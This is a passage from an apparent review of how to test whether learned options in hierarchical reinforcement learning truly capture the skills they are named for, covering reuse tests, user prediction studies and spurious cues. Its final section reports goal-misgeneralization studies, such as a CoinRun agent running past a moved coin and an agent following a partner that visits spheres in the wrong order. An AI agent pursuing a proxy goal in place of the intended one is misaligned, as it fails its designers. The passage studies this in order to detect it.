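If an option is the skill "open the door", it should also help in other tasks that require opening doors. In a reuse test, the tester freezes the option, gives the agent a new task that needs the skill, and measures the agent's success or learning speed. The new task should change what comes before and after the skill. Otherwise, an option that combines opening the door with walking to the old goal may pass.

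The test should compare an agent that reuses the options with one that learns from scratch and one that has the same number of unrelated options. Experiments by Nachum and colleagues suggest that committing to almost any behaviour for several steps can improve exploration. If unrelated options help just as much, the improvement is not evidence for the named skill.

An option can fail a reuse test even when it has learned the intended skill. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent can't readily reuse behaviour from one task in another unless it describes both in the same terms. For example, a skill for opening doors should ignore the door's colour and the shape of the key. Their skills therefore use predictions about outcomes that matter in many tasks. In their experiments, which date from 2021 or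 earlier, agents learned these skills from demonstrations and then learned entirely new tasks considerably faster.

A description can also leave out too much. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which two states look identical after simplification, but the same action leads to a different place from each. This could happen with a door if the description didn't distinguish between doors that open inwards and doors that open outwards.

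A stronger reuse test puts named options in unfamiliar sequences, as Andreas and colleagues did with policy sketches. Even success on this test doesn't show exactly what each option contributed.

### Asking people to predict an option

The tests so far do not measure whether people can tell what an option does. To find out, researchers have to involve people who did not build the agent.

A study could show participants several runs of an option along with its label or description, then give them a new starting state and ask where the option will take the agent, what it will do next and when it will stop. A second group would answer the same questions without seeing the label or description. If the first group does better, the label or description has helped people predict the option's behavior. The starting states must be new because participants could otherwise answer by remembering the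 runs they had seen.

Searches up to early October 2026 for user studies of options, learned skills and hierarchical agents found none that did this with options learned from the task reward. Researchers who call such options interpretable usually rely on their own judgement. Klissarov and colleagues call the options' interpretability "obvious" in the experiment with the hopping robot and blocks of ice. Kamat and Precup describe their options as "intuitive" based on visualisations and videos. These judgements may be right, but the researchers knew which option was running and were looking for a pattern.

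The methods for a proper test already exist in research on agents without options. In *RACCER* (2023), participants saw an agent in ten states and then predicted its actions in ten others without any explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had people predict an agent's next action, read an explanation and then predict again. The odds of a correct answer were about 4 to 18 times higher with the method's explanations than with two other kinds of explanation or none. There was no significant difference between the method's explanations and those written by human experts.

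The closest study of longer behaviours is by Verma and colleagues. They taught people the rules of a game similar to *The Legend of Zelda*, showed them a starting state and an end state, and asked them to choose the sequence that would take the agent from one to the other. One group of 41 worked with descriptions of individual key presses, and another of 43 worked with six discovered capabilities, such as defeating the monster. The second group gave more correct answers and was significantly faster on all five questions.

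This supports the idea that people reason more easily about larger units of behaviour. But the two groups chose between different sets of answers, and a few capabilities may be quicker to read than a long list of keys. Also, the agents whose capabilities the algorithm described used hand-written rules or search, so the study doesn't show that people would understand learned options equally well.

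Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, asked 30 people to rate hierarchical agents out of 5 on whether they followed written instructions. In a rescue game, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another. In a kitchen, it had to chop vegetables in a given order. A language model turned each instruction into either a reward that could refer to the agent's current and previous options, or an ordinary reward that could use only states and actions. All the rated agents had completed the task.

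| Instruction | Reward that could refer to options | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one type of supply at a time | 4.76 | 2.42 |
| Chop vegetables in order | 4.47 | 1.70 |

The ratings show that agents can complete a task without following the designer's instructions for how to do it, and that named options make some instructions easier to express, since a reward for delivering one type at a time has to refer to the previous delivery. Ratings for avoiding hazards while carrying supplies were similar under both kinds of reward. But Qian and colleagues had defined the options in advance, and participants judged the agent's behaviour after watching it, which is easier than predicting it.

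How much people like an explanation is a poor measure of how well they can predict the agent. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of a robot that talks with groups of people, 20 participants compared hierarchical and flat explanations of the robot's behaviour. They chose the hierarchical explanation 45 times out of 80 and preferred it overall, but neither kind improved their predictions of what the robot would do. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement, but the result is a good reason to measure predictions separately from preferences.

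Emunds and colleagues instead measured the complexity of the rules that choose between skills. One rule-based high-level policy for Seaquest averaged three checks per decision, compared with 23.56 for an older system whose rules chose individual actions. Simpler rules should be easier to follow, but they left a user study for future work. The measure also doesn't cover the neural networks that carry out the skills, so a user who knows why the agent chose "rescue divers" may still not know which way the submarine will turn.

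### When an option follows the wrong cue

An option can pass all five kinds of test and still be the wrong skill if every test situation resembles those it was trained on. This happens when the option has learned to follow a feature that happened to coincide with the intended goal during training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem in agents without options in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the platform game CoinRun, they trained an agent on many levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it was pursuing a different goal from the one its designers intended. In another game, agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys when they already had more than they could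 use.

In a second paper on goal misgeneralisation, from 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues stressed that it can occur even when the training reward is correct. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and lost reward.

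A "get key" option has the same fault if it learned to go to the lamp because the key was always under it. Starting the option from many different places will not reveal the fault as long as the key stays under the lamp. Labels will agree with the option's use, removing the option will prevent the agent from getting the key, and people will correctly predict where the option goes. The option will also pass a reuse test in any new task where the key is under the lamp.

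To detect the problem, a tester has to separate the features that coincided in training:

| Test situation | Option that follows the key | Option that follows the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Key under the lamp | Reaches the key | Reaches the key |
| Key away from the lamp | Reaches the key | Goes to the lamp |

Testers need to report the success rate for each situation separately. If only one test in a hundred moves the key, an option that always goes to the lamp scores 99% overall but 0% when the key has moved. Testers also have to think of the lamp as a possible cue, and in a large environment many other features could coincide with the goal.

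No published experiment appears to have tested a single option learned from the task reward in this way, but some newer work comes close. Yang and colleagues traced a robot's flips to a classifier that affected the reward for its skills and relied on the colour of the ground. Qian and colleagues found a similar fault in some of the ordinary rewards that a language model wrote. These rewards couldn't refer to the previous option, so they used the agent's current location to infer which item it had last delivered, which led to unintended behaviour.

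To test how missing cues affect hierarchical agents, Emunds and colleagues removed all the threats from Seaquest and Kangaroo after training, which should make the games easier. The agents without named skills did worse or already had low scores. NEXUS agents whose high-level policies used written rules were more robust and improved in Seaquest, although a purely rule-based version did worse in Kangaroo.

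The version with a learned high-level policy was less robust in these two games, although it had the same kinds of skill rewards. This suggests that some of the failures came from choosing the wrong skill, for example by continuing to look for enemies that were no longer there. The experiment can't confirm this, because the different high-level policies also gave the skills different experience during training. Running each skill separately in the simplified games would help show whether the skills themselves still worked.
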